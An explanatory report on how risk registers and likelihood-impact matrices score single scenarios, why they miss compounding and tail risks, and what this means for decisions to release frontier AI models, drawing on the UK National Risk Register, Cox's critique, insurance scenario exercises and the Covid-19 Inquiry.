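# Single-scenario and compounding risk assessment in decisions to release frontier AI models

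## What is a risk register, and what does it mean to score one scenario?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Before releasing one, a company has to judge whether the harm the model could do is acceptable. The company then makes a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, to whom, and in what form.

Many of the methods for such judgements come from older fields. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They strongly recommended that AI developers adopt one of the simplest, the likelihood-impact matrix, which places each risk on a grid by likelihood band and impact band. They also warned that established techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. The risks in a matrix usually come from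 a risk register, which lists each risk with its description, likelihood, impact, owner and planned measures.

The person filling in a register entry normally does a single-scenario assessment, which means picking one version of the risk, called a scenario, and scoring only that. This method suits events that occur separately and are largely unrelated. It is less clear that it suits an AI model, because millions of people may use the same model at once, its safeguards may share a weakness, and a stronger model usually follows within months. Compounding is the general term for the ways risks combine under conditions like these.

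### The fields of an entry

Britain's register is a good example because the government publishes its scales along with its scores. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and is written for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public bodies. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

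One of the new entries concerns a cyber attack on data infrastructure. In this scenario, attackers get into one or more colocation data centres, where many firms keep their servers, and take customer data, intellectual property and operational details. Disaster recovery takes days or weeks, and restoring the lost information could take years. The government puts the likelihood at 5 to 25% and the impact at "moderate". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, "moderate" means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

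A department or other public body owns each risk and scores it. Outside experts then challenge the score, according to the method chapter of the previous edition (2025) of the UK government's *National Risk Register*. The last field lists the capabilities responders would need.

Both scores run from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands and impact levels below come from the 2026 edition. The figures for deaths and cost are the sample indicators from the 2025 edition, and the new cyber entry is consistent with them.

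| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Likelihood here means the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. That period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these threats change quickly, and five years for all other risks. The same score can therefore stand for different yearly odds. A 5% chance is about 2.5% a year over two years, but about 1% a year over five. Assessors estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they weigh the intent of possible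 attackers against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. The top band starts as low as 25% because every risk on the list is fairly unlikely.

Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Under the 2025 method, assessors score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. The UK government's 2026 guide adds that the most severe consequences drive the result. Under either version, a flood that kills 30 people and a bank failure that kills nobody can get the same overall score. Each one-point increase represents about five times as many deaths and ten times the cost.

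The eight "linked scenarios" are probably alternative versions of individual risks, in which case "linked" does not mean that two emergencies happen at once. In the 2025 edition, a number with a letter marks one of several scenarios of the same risk, such as coastal, river and surface water flooding. The UK government lists these scenarios separately when their effects, or the planning for them, would differ considerably. On the 2026 matrix, there are exactly eight more lettered entries than risks they belong to, which matches the number of linked scenarios.

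### The worst plausible version

The owner scores the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. In safety engineering, Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* similarly distinguishes the worst-case accident, the most harmful one that is physically possible, however improbable, from the worst credible accident, the most harmful one that a reasonable person would believe could happen. The British scenario is a worst credible case. For a pandemic, it assumes that half the population falls ill, and the government says that the true share could be higher or lower.

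This suits the register's purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, which announced the 2026 edition, describes the register as a planning tool rather than a prediction. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to hold in reserve needs one demanding, believable case to plan around. A company deciding whether to release a model, however, is deciding whether to create a risk, so it needs some idea of everything that could follow, including cases that a planner may sensibly leave out.

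The register covers acute risks, which are discrete, time-limited events that call for an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. It deliberately excludes chronic risks, which are continuous problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The UK government assesses 26 chronic risks, including artificial intelligence, separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). According to the 2025 register, this is because scoring by probability and impact works less well for systemic, lasting problems.

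The two classes affect each other. Climate change, for instance, makes floods more frequent and more severe. At every update, the owner of an acute risk must now give evidence of how chronic risks affect it, but still has to fit the findings into the same two scores.

### From one scenario to a curve

A fuller definition of risk has been available for decades. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, began with three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a triplet (s, p, x) of scenario, probability and consequence. There are many things that can happen, so a risk analysis produces many triplets, and Kaplan and Garrick defined the risk as the whole set:

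R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A register entry is one member of that set. The attack on data infrastructure, this time with invented figures, illustrates how much one entry can leave out. Each row describes a possible worst attack of the next two years, so only one row can come true. Kaplan and Garrick require this so that the same event isn't counted twice. In the remaining 69.9% of cases, no attack worth recording occurs.

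| Worst attack in two years | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Chance of this loss or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. One data centre stops for a day | 20% | £10 million | £2 million | 30.1% |
| B. Several data centres stop for weeks | 8% | £300 million | £24 million | 10.1% |
| C. A whole region loses its data and backups | 2% | £2 billion | £40 million | 2.1% |
| D. Payments, hospitals and telephones fail nationwide | 0.1% | £40 billion | £40 million | 0.1% |

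The expected loss is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over all outcomes. Here that is 2 + 24 + 40 + 40, or £106 million. This is the average loss over very many such two-year periods, and the loss in any single period would be a different amount.

Each figure in the last column is the sum of the probabilities in that row and all the rows below it. A loss of at least £2 billion happens in row C or row D, so its probability is 2% + 0.1% = 2.1%. Plotted against the losses, these figures make a staircase that falls from left to right. Kaplan and Garrick smoothed the staircase into what they called the risk curve, also known as the exceedance curve. It gives, for each level of harm, the probability of at least that much harm.

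Suppose an assessor has to turn this table into one register entry and judges rows C and D too unlikely to plan for. Row B is then the reasonable worst case. Its 8% scores 4 for likelihood and its £300 million scores 3 for impact, the same scores as the real entry. The entry is a single point on the exceedance curve, at £300 million. Row B accounts for £24 million of the £106 million expected loss, under a quarter, while the two discarded rows account for three-quarters. Another assessor might have kept row C and scored the same risk 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Both assessors would have followed the definition of a reasonable worst case, because it gives no figure for "highly unlikely".

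An entry's expected loss doesn't show how destructive the scenario would be. Rows C and D both contribute £40 million, yet D is twenty times as destructive, and a country that could absorb C might not recover from D. Many people do define risk as expected loss, and Aven (2010) put that definition first in a list of typical ones, but Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, not probability *times* consequence, and that it takes the whole curve to convey it. They wanted a family of curves, since the probabilities are themselves uncertain. The British register goes less far, using lines on each risk's own chart to show how unsure the assessors are.

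No such table can list everything that might go wrong, an objection critics raised against the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the objection and proposed adding a row called "other" for every scenario that nobody has thought of. The assessor then has to estimate how much probability belongs in that row. Kaplan and Garrick noted that one piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the technology has been in use. For a new AI model it is rather weak, because the record comes from earlier, less capable models.

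### What a release decision covers

The decision to release a frontier model starts before the public gets it, with internal use, when the company's own staff and automated systems begin to work with the model. The company can switch the model off at any time, but it cannot as easily undo what the model has already done, such as writing code into the company's systems, or recover a copy that a thief has taken.

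With limited access, selected outsiders such as testers, government bodies or a few trusted customers use the model over the internet while it runs on servers the company controls. The company knows who they are and can close their accounts. General access opens the same arrangement to anyone who signs up, often through other firms' products. The company can still tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but by then many businesses may depend on it, and any malicious users will keep what they have learned from it.

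A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and together they are the model. If the developer makes them downloadable, anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, train the safeguards out of it and pass it on. The developer can take down the original link but cannot recall the copies.

This changes which scenarios belong in the table. If a company can withdraw a model, it can reasonably expect to stop its use after the first serious incident, so it can assess the risk over a limited period, as the British government does with its two- and five-year periods. Once the weights are out, the period has no such limit, and the table has to cover whatever people do with the weights for as long as they are useful, including with tools that nobody has built yet. One model can therefore need four different sets of triplets, and a reader given a single score for "the model"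 can't tell which set the assessor used.

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to assess risks before training and again before deployment, and to keep repeating the assessment. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 94% agreed that companies should assess risks before training and 98% agreed that they should do so before deployment.

### Interaction, dependence and accumulation

So far each row of the table has stood alone. Compounding covers three ways in which that assumption can fail.

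Two harms interact when they do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. Alcohol and sleeping tablets each make a person drowsy, but someone who takes both may stop breathing. The 2025 register has a national example, in which a pandemic that arrives when antibiotics no longer work could kill more people through the bacterial infections that follow the virus. In Kaplan and Garrick's notation, interaction makes *x*, the consequence, larger for the pair than for the two scenarios added together.

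Dependence concerns *p*. One event changes the probability of another, or both share a cause. When the power fails in a house, for example, the freezer and the electric heating stop together because both need electricity. The UK government expects a national power outage to spread in this way to water, communications and transport. Suppose a power failure and a water failure each have a 1% chance. If they were independent, both would happen in 0.01% of cases. If the water fails in half of all power failures, both happen in 0.5% of cases, fifty times as often, although the two register entries would look the same in both cases.

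The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in *National Security* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the British government encourages policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at every update. But the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in *Are we ready?* (November 2026) that current plans largely deal with one emergency at a time, and not with several that happen together or set one another off.

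Accumulation means that small risks or harms add up across users, releases, developers or time. A driver with a one in 10,000 chance of a collision on each trip has little reason to worry about any single trip. But at two trips a day, the driver will make 10,000 trips in just under fourteen years. If the chance stays the same and the trips are independent, the probability of at least one collision over that time is about 63%.

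## What does a single likelihood and impact score leave out?

Many organisations multiply likelihood and impact scores and rank their risks by the product, which can give the same rank to risks with very different expected losses. The British government plots its scores on a grid instead of multiplying them, but its scoring bands can be used to show the problem. Under those bands, a 30% chance of losing £5 million scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, while a 0.1% chance of losing £40 billion scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Both products are 5, but the expected losses are £1.5 million and £40 million.

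Multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score fails because the scores are ranks, which show the order of risks but not how far apart they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that sums and products of ranks have no defined meaning, even though risk assessors routinely calculate them.

Adding the British scores would work better, since each step on either scale means roughly five times the likelihood or five times the deaths. But assessors lose detail when they put a risk in a band, and addition can't restore it. A risk that scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact may have a 5% chance of killing 41 people (about 2 expected deaths) or a 25% chance of killing 200 (50 expected deaths).

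### Cox's critique

The best-known critique of the method is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. In other pairs, the smaller risk can get the higher rating.

Krisper retells a case of this kind from Cox's work. One fuel system leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The one-ounce leak is rated negligible in severity and medium in overall risk, while the ten-pound leak is rated high in overall risk. But the one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much fuel as the other system loses.

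Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events are rarer. Suppose a two-by-two grid has scales that run from 0 to 1, each split at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are under 0.5, medium if one is over, and high if both are. Suppose also that likelihood and impact add up to 0.75 for every risk being ranked. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is then low, with a product of 0.14, while a risk with likelihood 0.6 and impact 0.15 is medium, with a product of only 0.09. The same reversal occurs for every pair of low and medium risks, so a random ranking would be better. AI misuse probably has the same negative correlation, since minor fraud is frequent and catastrophes are very rare.

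Cox then worked out what a matrix would need in order to be at least roughly right. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the proofs. Cox set three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A rise in likelihood and impact must not take a risk from green to red without passing through a colour in between.
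- Equal risks must get equal colours, at least for red and green.

The last condition can't hold for every colour. Risks with the same product of likelihood and impact lie on a downward-sloping curve, but cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so some cells always contain a mixture of risks that should have different colours.

Under the three conditions, every cell in the lowest likelihood band must be green, including the one with the highest impact. The band reaches down to a probability of zero, so each of its cells contains some risks as small as those in the green corner. The same holds for the lowest impact band, and the bands next to these two can't contain any red. A three-colour matrix with three or four bands on each side has only one valid colouring. The Society of Petroleum Engineers published a review of 30 oil and gas papers that used matrices, and most of those papers had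 coloured the cells inconsistently.

Rating a very unlikely disaster green is defensible if impact has a maximum, because that also limits the expected loss, but the British scale has no maximum.

### The open top band

The top impact band starts at just over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. It is still the highest of five in the 2026 edition, and the accompanying guide describes it only as large numbers of casualties and deaths and high economic costs. On the 2026 matrix, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply both score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The Record associates COVID-19 with more than 200,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. If the scale for deaths continued upwards, with each band's upper limit five times the previous one, 200,000 deaths would score 8.

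Because the top band has no upper limit, a measure that cut the deaths in a scenario from 200,000 to 2,000 would leave the score at 5. A department that allocated money by score would see no benefit from that measure. Cox found more generally that the categories of a risk matrix are not a sound basis for allocating resources effectively.

The lowest likelihood band is also very wide. According to a description of the government's internal method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government generally lists a risk only if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. The band's upper limit of 0.2% over two years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times that minimum. The cell where this band meets the open impact band is therefore the least precise on the grid. An AI developer would put most of the catastrophes people fear from frontier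 models in this cell.

### Seven dimensions in one score

Combining the seven impact dimensions into one score discards more detail. The UK government's older *National risk register of civil emergencies* took an unweighted average of five dimensions. A disaster that scored 5 on one dimension and 0 on the other four averaged 1, the same as a nuisance that scored 1 on all five. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives no formula, and in the 2026 edition the most severe consequences mainly determine the result.

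If that means taking the highest score, it solves the problem with the average, but a disaster that scores 5 on one dimension gets the same overall score as one that scores 5 on all seven. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows one matrix to cover several kinds of loss if assessors can express them all in common terms, such as money. The register's dimensions, which include public outrage and damage to international relations, have no such common unit.

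A failure of the water supply moved from the lowest impact band in the 2025 edition to the highest a year later. The UK government attributes the change to further analysis, which indicated far greater effects on essential services than it had expected. The new way of combining the dimensions may also have contributed.

The score barely counts some harms. Assessors focus primarily on effects within the United Kingdom, even when the event happens abroad. That is reasonable for national planning, but a company that used the same method for a model it sells in a hundred countries would leave out most of the people it could harm. The government also collects evidence on whether a scenario would harm vulnerable groups the most, but it reports this in words alongside the scores.

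### How the list divides up the risks

Scores also depend on how a developer divides risks into entries. Suppose an AI developer lists ten independent ways its model could contribute to a serious cyber attack, each with a 0.9% chance of happening during the assessment period. On the British scale, each scores 2 for likelihood. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%, so a single entry called "serious cyber attack" would score 4. If company policy requires action on any likelihood score of 3 or more, the developer would have to act if it used the single entry, but not if it listed the same model's risks as ten entries.

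The exact figure depends on whether the attacks are independent. If the ten attacks always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 0.9%, and if no two could happen in the same period, it would be 9%. A register doesn't contain the information needed to work out where a real list falls between these limits.

To protect sensitive information, the British government groups some risks in its National Risk Register and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. Ten attacks that each score 2 for likelihood would appear as one group that scores 2. The Record reported that the 2023 edition grouped cyber attacks on infrastructure as "moderate" but rated a failure of the national electricity system, which a cyber attack could cause, as "catastrophic".

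### Same score, different tail

Even with a fixed list, two risks can have the same reasonable worst case but differ in the outcomes beyond it. The figures below are invented. In both columns, the owner scored the 100-death scenario and excluded the worse outcome as highly unlikely.

| | Explosion at a chemical plant | Escape of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Scored scenario | 2% chance of 100 deaths | 2% chance of 100 deaths |
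| Likelihood and impact scores | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Excluded outcome | 0.1% chance of 200 deaths | 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths |
| Expected deaths, both outcomes | 2.2 | 102 |

An explosion can kill only people near the plant, whereas a virus can keep spreading. The two exceedance curves match up to 100 deaths and then separate. Nearly all of the difference between the risks is in the tail, the part of the curve that covers rare, very large losses.

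A single position on the matrix also doesn't show how unsure the assessors are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 entry for a digital outage has a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Together, these ranges cover nine of the matrix's 25 cells.

### Links between entries

The 2026 guide advises businesses to consider how their emergency plans would work if power and water failed at the same time. The matrix doesn't connect its entries for these two failures, so a reader who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance of losing both.

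Adding up the harm from the two entries can cause the opposite error, because the power scenario already includes the loss of water and that harm may be counted twice. Correcting either error requires separate methods for combining dependent risks.

### How people read a matrix

These problems would matter less if readers understood the bands and allowed for them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested this with 2,699 members of the British public. The experiments used the British register's likelihood bands and fictional flood risks called A and B.

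In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood the most. This is hard to judge from ranks because a fall from 5 to 4 is far larger in percentage points than a fall from 2 to 1. Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18. Only people who saw the logarithmic matrix scored significantly higher than those who saw the text, and the difference was small.

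The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups had read that each band stood for five times the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the 1 to 625 labels. A clear advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels. So people had trouble keeping the real scale in mind even after an explanation, and those who saw the 1 to 625 labels still got over 40% of the answers wrong. The participants were not professional risk managers, who might do better, and too few had used a matrix before to show whether experience helps.

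Since 2023, the British register has used cells that grow in size, but it has kept the labels 1 to 5. In these experiments, the labels made far more difference than the cell sizes.

Colour can also mislead people. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, found in other studies that people prefer measures that move a risk from one colour to another. This bias was strongest in highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use a matrix at work. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

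### What a matrix is good for

Krisper would abandon matrices and estimate ranges and probabilities instead. Most practitioners still use matrices, for some good reasons. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data. People from different departments can place forty risks on a grid in an afternoon, and a director can take in the result in a minute. The experiments give this some support, since people in the second one who saw either kind of matrix scored about 14 out of 24 overall, against 12.9 for those who read text.

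Standards and official guidance also accept the method. The 2009 edition of IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, describes the matrix as a way to rank risks and to screen them when there are many. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also allows developers to present their estimates in a matrix. But these endorsements are weaker evidence for frontier AI than for factories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management standards specific to AI were written for narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

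Matrices are common in workplace safety, where the preferred practice, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, is to use red and green to inform a decision rather than dictate it. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells risk management software, argues that the time people spend debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking the critical controls.

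The defence is strongest when someone has to decide what to examine first. A developer might have fifty threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to serious harm, and enough staff to study ten this month. A matrix is a reasonable way to choose, as long as the risks are far apart in size and the other forty stay on the list. A mistake in the ranking then causes some delay. A matrix is also reasonable for emergency planning, where many different disasters need the same hospital beds and generators.

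The defence is much weaker when a low score ends the inquiry, because a rare catastrophe may get the same green cell as a trivial fault. It fails when a company has to decide whether all the listed risks together are acceptable, because releasing a model means taking on all the low risks at once. IEC 31010 warned in 2009 that users of a matrix cannot aggregate risks, since no set number of low risks counts as a medium one.

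## How is a worst case chosen, and what happened when Britain planned for one?

A matrix can rank only the scenarios someone has chosen to include. Governments, banks and insurers choose them differently because they want to know different things about a disaster.

### Six methods

The British government uses reasonable worst-case scenarios to work out what its responders should be able to cope with. The department that owns a risk excludes versions that are too improbable. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the cut-off in 2014 and 2016 as a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. The chosen scenario must also represent the consequences well enough to plan around. Planners then use it to estimate how many beds, vehicles and staff they need.

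A stress test shows whether an organisation would survive a particular shock. A regulator might describe a deep recession in which house prices fall by a third. Each bank works out how much it would lose on its loans, subtracts that from its capital and checks whether enough is left. Nobody has to estimate how likely the recession is. An AI developer could test its safeguards in the same way, by assuming that a thousand skilled people spend a month trying to get past its filters and estimating how many would succeed before staff noticed. The result applies only to the shock tested, and a worse or different one might still break the safeguards.

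In a reverse stress test, the analyst assumes a failure, such as a bank's collapse, and works back to the events that could have caused it. An AI developer could assume that its model has helped someone start an epidemic. For that to happen, the filters must have missed the requests, the staff who monitor accounts must have missed the user, and the user must have had access to a laboratory. The analyst then looks for a plausible way for all three to happen together. This method suits compounding risks because it can find combinations of small failures that nobody would have listed as risks, though it does not show how likely those combinations are.

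Insurers worry most about a single event that produces claims on thousands of policies at once. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has therefore studied prescribed disaster scenarios for decades. Every firm applies the same disaster to its own policies and estimates its loss. Because the disaster is the same for all of them, adding up the estimates can reveal a concentration of losses that no firm could see alone.

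A planner can also test one plan against a varied set of scenarios to find where it fails. The scenarios have to differ in kind as well as severity. Testing the plan against ten increasingly deadly influenza pandemics would show little about how well it would work against a disease that spreads through water or insects. A varied set takes more work, and the planner still has to decide when it is varied enough.

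Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from whichever option would have been best. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the invented example below, a company is deciding how to release a model. All figures are in millions of pounds, and the losses include the benefits people miss if the company holds the model back.

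| Option | Loss if model is harmless | Loss if model helps attackers | Regret if harmless | Regret if it helps attackers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Limited access | 100 | 350 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| No release | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

A company that looked only at the worst loss would not release the model, because that option has the smallest worst-case loss, £300 million. Under minimax regret it would choose limited access, which can never leave it more than £100 million worse off than the best choice. But minimax regret gives the same answer whether the chance that the model helps attackers is 1% or 90%. The answer could also change if someone added a third possibility, such as a £40 billion disaster, so whoever decides which outcomes go into the table is still choosing a worst case.

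### Imagined disasters and insurers' estimates

All six methods depend on somebody having thought of the disaster, or at least of the failure it would lead to. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central difficulty with frontier AI. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. People who reason only from experience tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an "other" row for unimagined scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues want to move as many scenarios as possible out of that row, and they propose a repeating procedure for doing so:

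1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a revised figure for the risk.
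5. It publishes the story and the revised figure.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how likely it is.

The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

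where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of λ a year, the expected loss over t years is λ × t × the average loss. With one catastrophe every 50 years on average and an average loss of £10 billion, the expected loss over five years is 0.02 × 5 × £10 billion, or £1 billion. A new story can change the estimate of the rate, the estimate of the losses, or both. This version assumes that the losses are independent of one another and of the number of events, so one catastrophe can't make the next more likely or more damaging. Carpenter and colleagues point out that far more complicated models are possible, but the simple one leaves out much of what makes risks compound.

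The procedure builds on an American exercise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States set up a programme in which the federal government shares extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Each year, the Treasury describes an attack and asks the insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium-137 explodes at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday at a named street corner in Atlanta. The Treasury also specified the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and the medical costs of workers in the area.

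In August 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposed that the American government run a similar exercise for AI. Four months earlier, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had gathered leading banks to discuss the threats from Claude Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. The 2026 terrorism exercise already came close to this subject, with a scenario in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware.

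Carpenter and colleagues make a good case that such an exercise is practical. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. The Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. An estimated 700 or more companies took part that year, compared with 57 in the Lloyd's exercises of 2023. Insurers have also estimated very large losses, including more than $240 billion for an attack on nuclear power plants that releases radioactive material.

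But the terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers estimate only what the attack would cost, while *Dark Speculation* also requires them to estimate how likely a scenario is. A flooded port or a ruined data centre costs a similar amount whatever caused the damage, so insurers can estimate the cost from experience. They have no comparable record for estimating how often an AI model will cause such damage. According to EconoFact, insurers often lack confidence that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data for predicting them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that traditional actuarial models will struggle to keep up with frontier AI, and that losses may be correlated because so many businesses rely on a few model providers.

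The 2026 essay concedes that AI catastrophes could be global and that one could raise the risk of others. A description of one attack on one site doesn't capture either possibility. Carpenter and colleagues reply that estimates for one kind of disaster can inform estimates for similar ones, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible stories. That depends on underwriters being able to tell which AI stories are implausible, and they have had little practice so far. The stories could be useful even if the estimates were poor, since a detailed account of a disaster often shows where someone could have stopped it.

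### Does more detail make a scenario less likely?

A common objection to elaborate scenarios is that each added detail lowers a scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged, because two things can't both happen more often than either one does. The chance of a caesium bomb on one particular corner at 11 on one particular Tuesday, for example, is practically zero. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 3%.

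People often find a story more probable when it has more detail, although added detail can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters asked about the suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability, on average, than those asked about the suspension alone. The detail in a vivid account of an AI takeover may likewise make it more persuasive.

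The objection is sound for any single story. But it is a different mistake to treat the probability of one detailed story as the probability of the whole risk, because the same harm can usually come about in many other ways. In the earlier example of an AI developer's list, ten routes to a serious cyber attack each had a 0.9% chance, but their combined chance was 8.6%.

An underwriter who reads about the Atlanta bomb should therefore estimate the probability of a class of events, such as any radioactive bomb in any large American city. The scenario's details still help in estimating the loss, which depends on the wind and on who works nearby. Like the rows in Kaplan and Garrick's table, the classes must not overlap. Carpenter and colleagues accept that requirement, but it is hard to meet for AI, where a single incident might be a cyber attack, a theft of model weights and a loss of control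 at once.

### Britain's influenza scenario

Britain's preparations for a pandemic show what can happen when a government relies on one worst case. Before 2020, its risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease in people. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was a new disease other than influenza, which assessors modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. Hallett, the judge who chairs the inquiry, compares the deaths that assessors expected in each:

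| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The assessments covered no pandemics other than influenza. Officials assumed that the influenza scenario would represent all pandemics well enough. Hallett calls the omission a fundamental error. She rejects the defence that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks.

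The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza figures left out their effect because it was considered hard to predict. For the other new disease, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. This difference accounts for some of the gap between 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from the other disease.

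Britain had planned for more deaths than Covid-19 caused, although the toll of more than 200,000 would presumably have been higher without lockdowns and vaccines. The plan failed because the scenario had led officials to focus on coping with mass illness instead of preventing it, and they gave too little thought to large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation. Planning for the scenario with the most deaths can leave planners unprepared for a less deadly event that calls for different equipment and skills.

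Assessing emergencies one at a time caused further problems. Nobody had fully assessed the risks of a lockdown, and the lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. Hallett describes how a disease can lead to government measures that require heavy borrowing, which then leaves less money for health care. In July 2019, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Katharine Hammond, the head of the unit responsible for the assessments, to warn that the method did not capture such connections well enough. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring, only months before the pandemic began.

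Hammond told the inquiry that no government can plan for everything. Her unit used its scenarios to identify capabilities it could adapt quickly, and it did not have the staff to work through several pandemics. This is a real constraint, because five scenarios for each of the 87 risks on the current register would mean 435 to write, score and keep up to date.

Hallett also knew which pandemic had come, but some of the warnings predated it. A 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic raised the concern that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In 2013, the committee whose advice informed the scenarios said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a new disease, but the health department still based its figures only on SARS. It is hard to say how many lives a wider set of scenarios would have saved, because Hallett found many other failings, including a pandemic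 strategy that dated from 2011 and an overly complicated system of responsible bodies.

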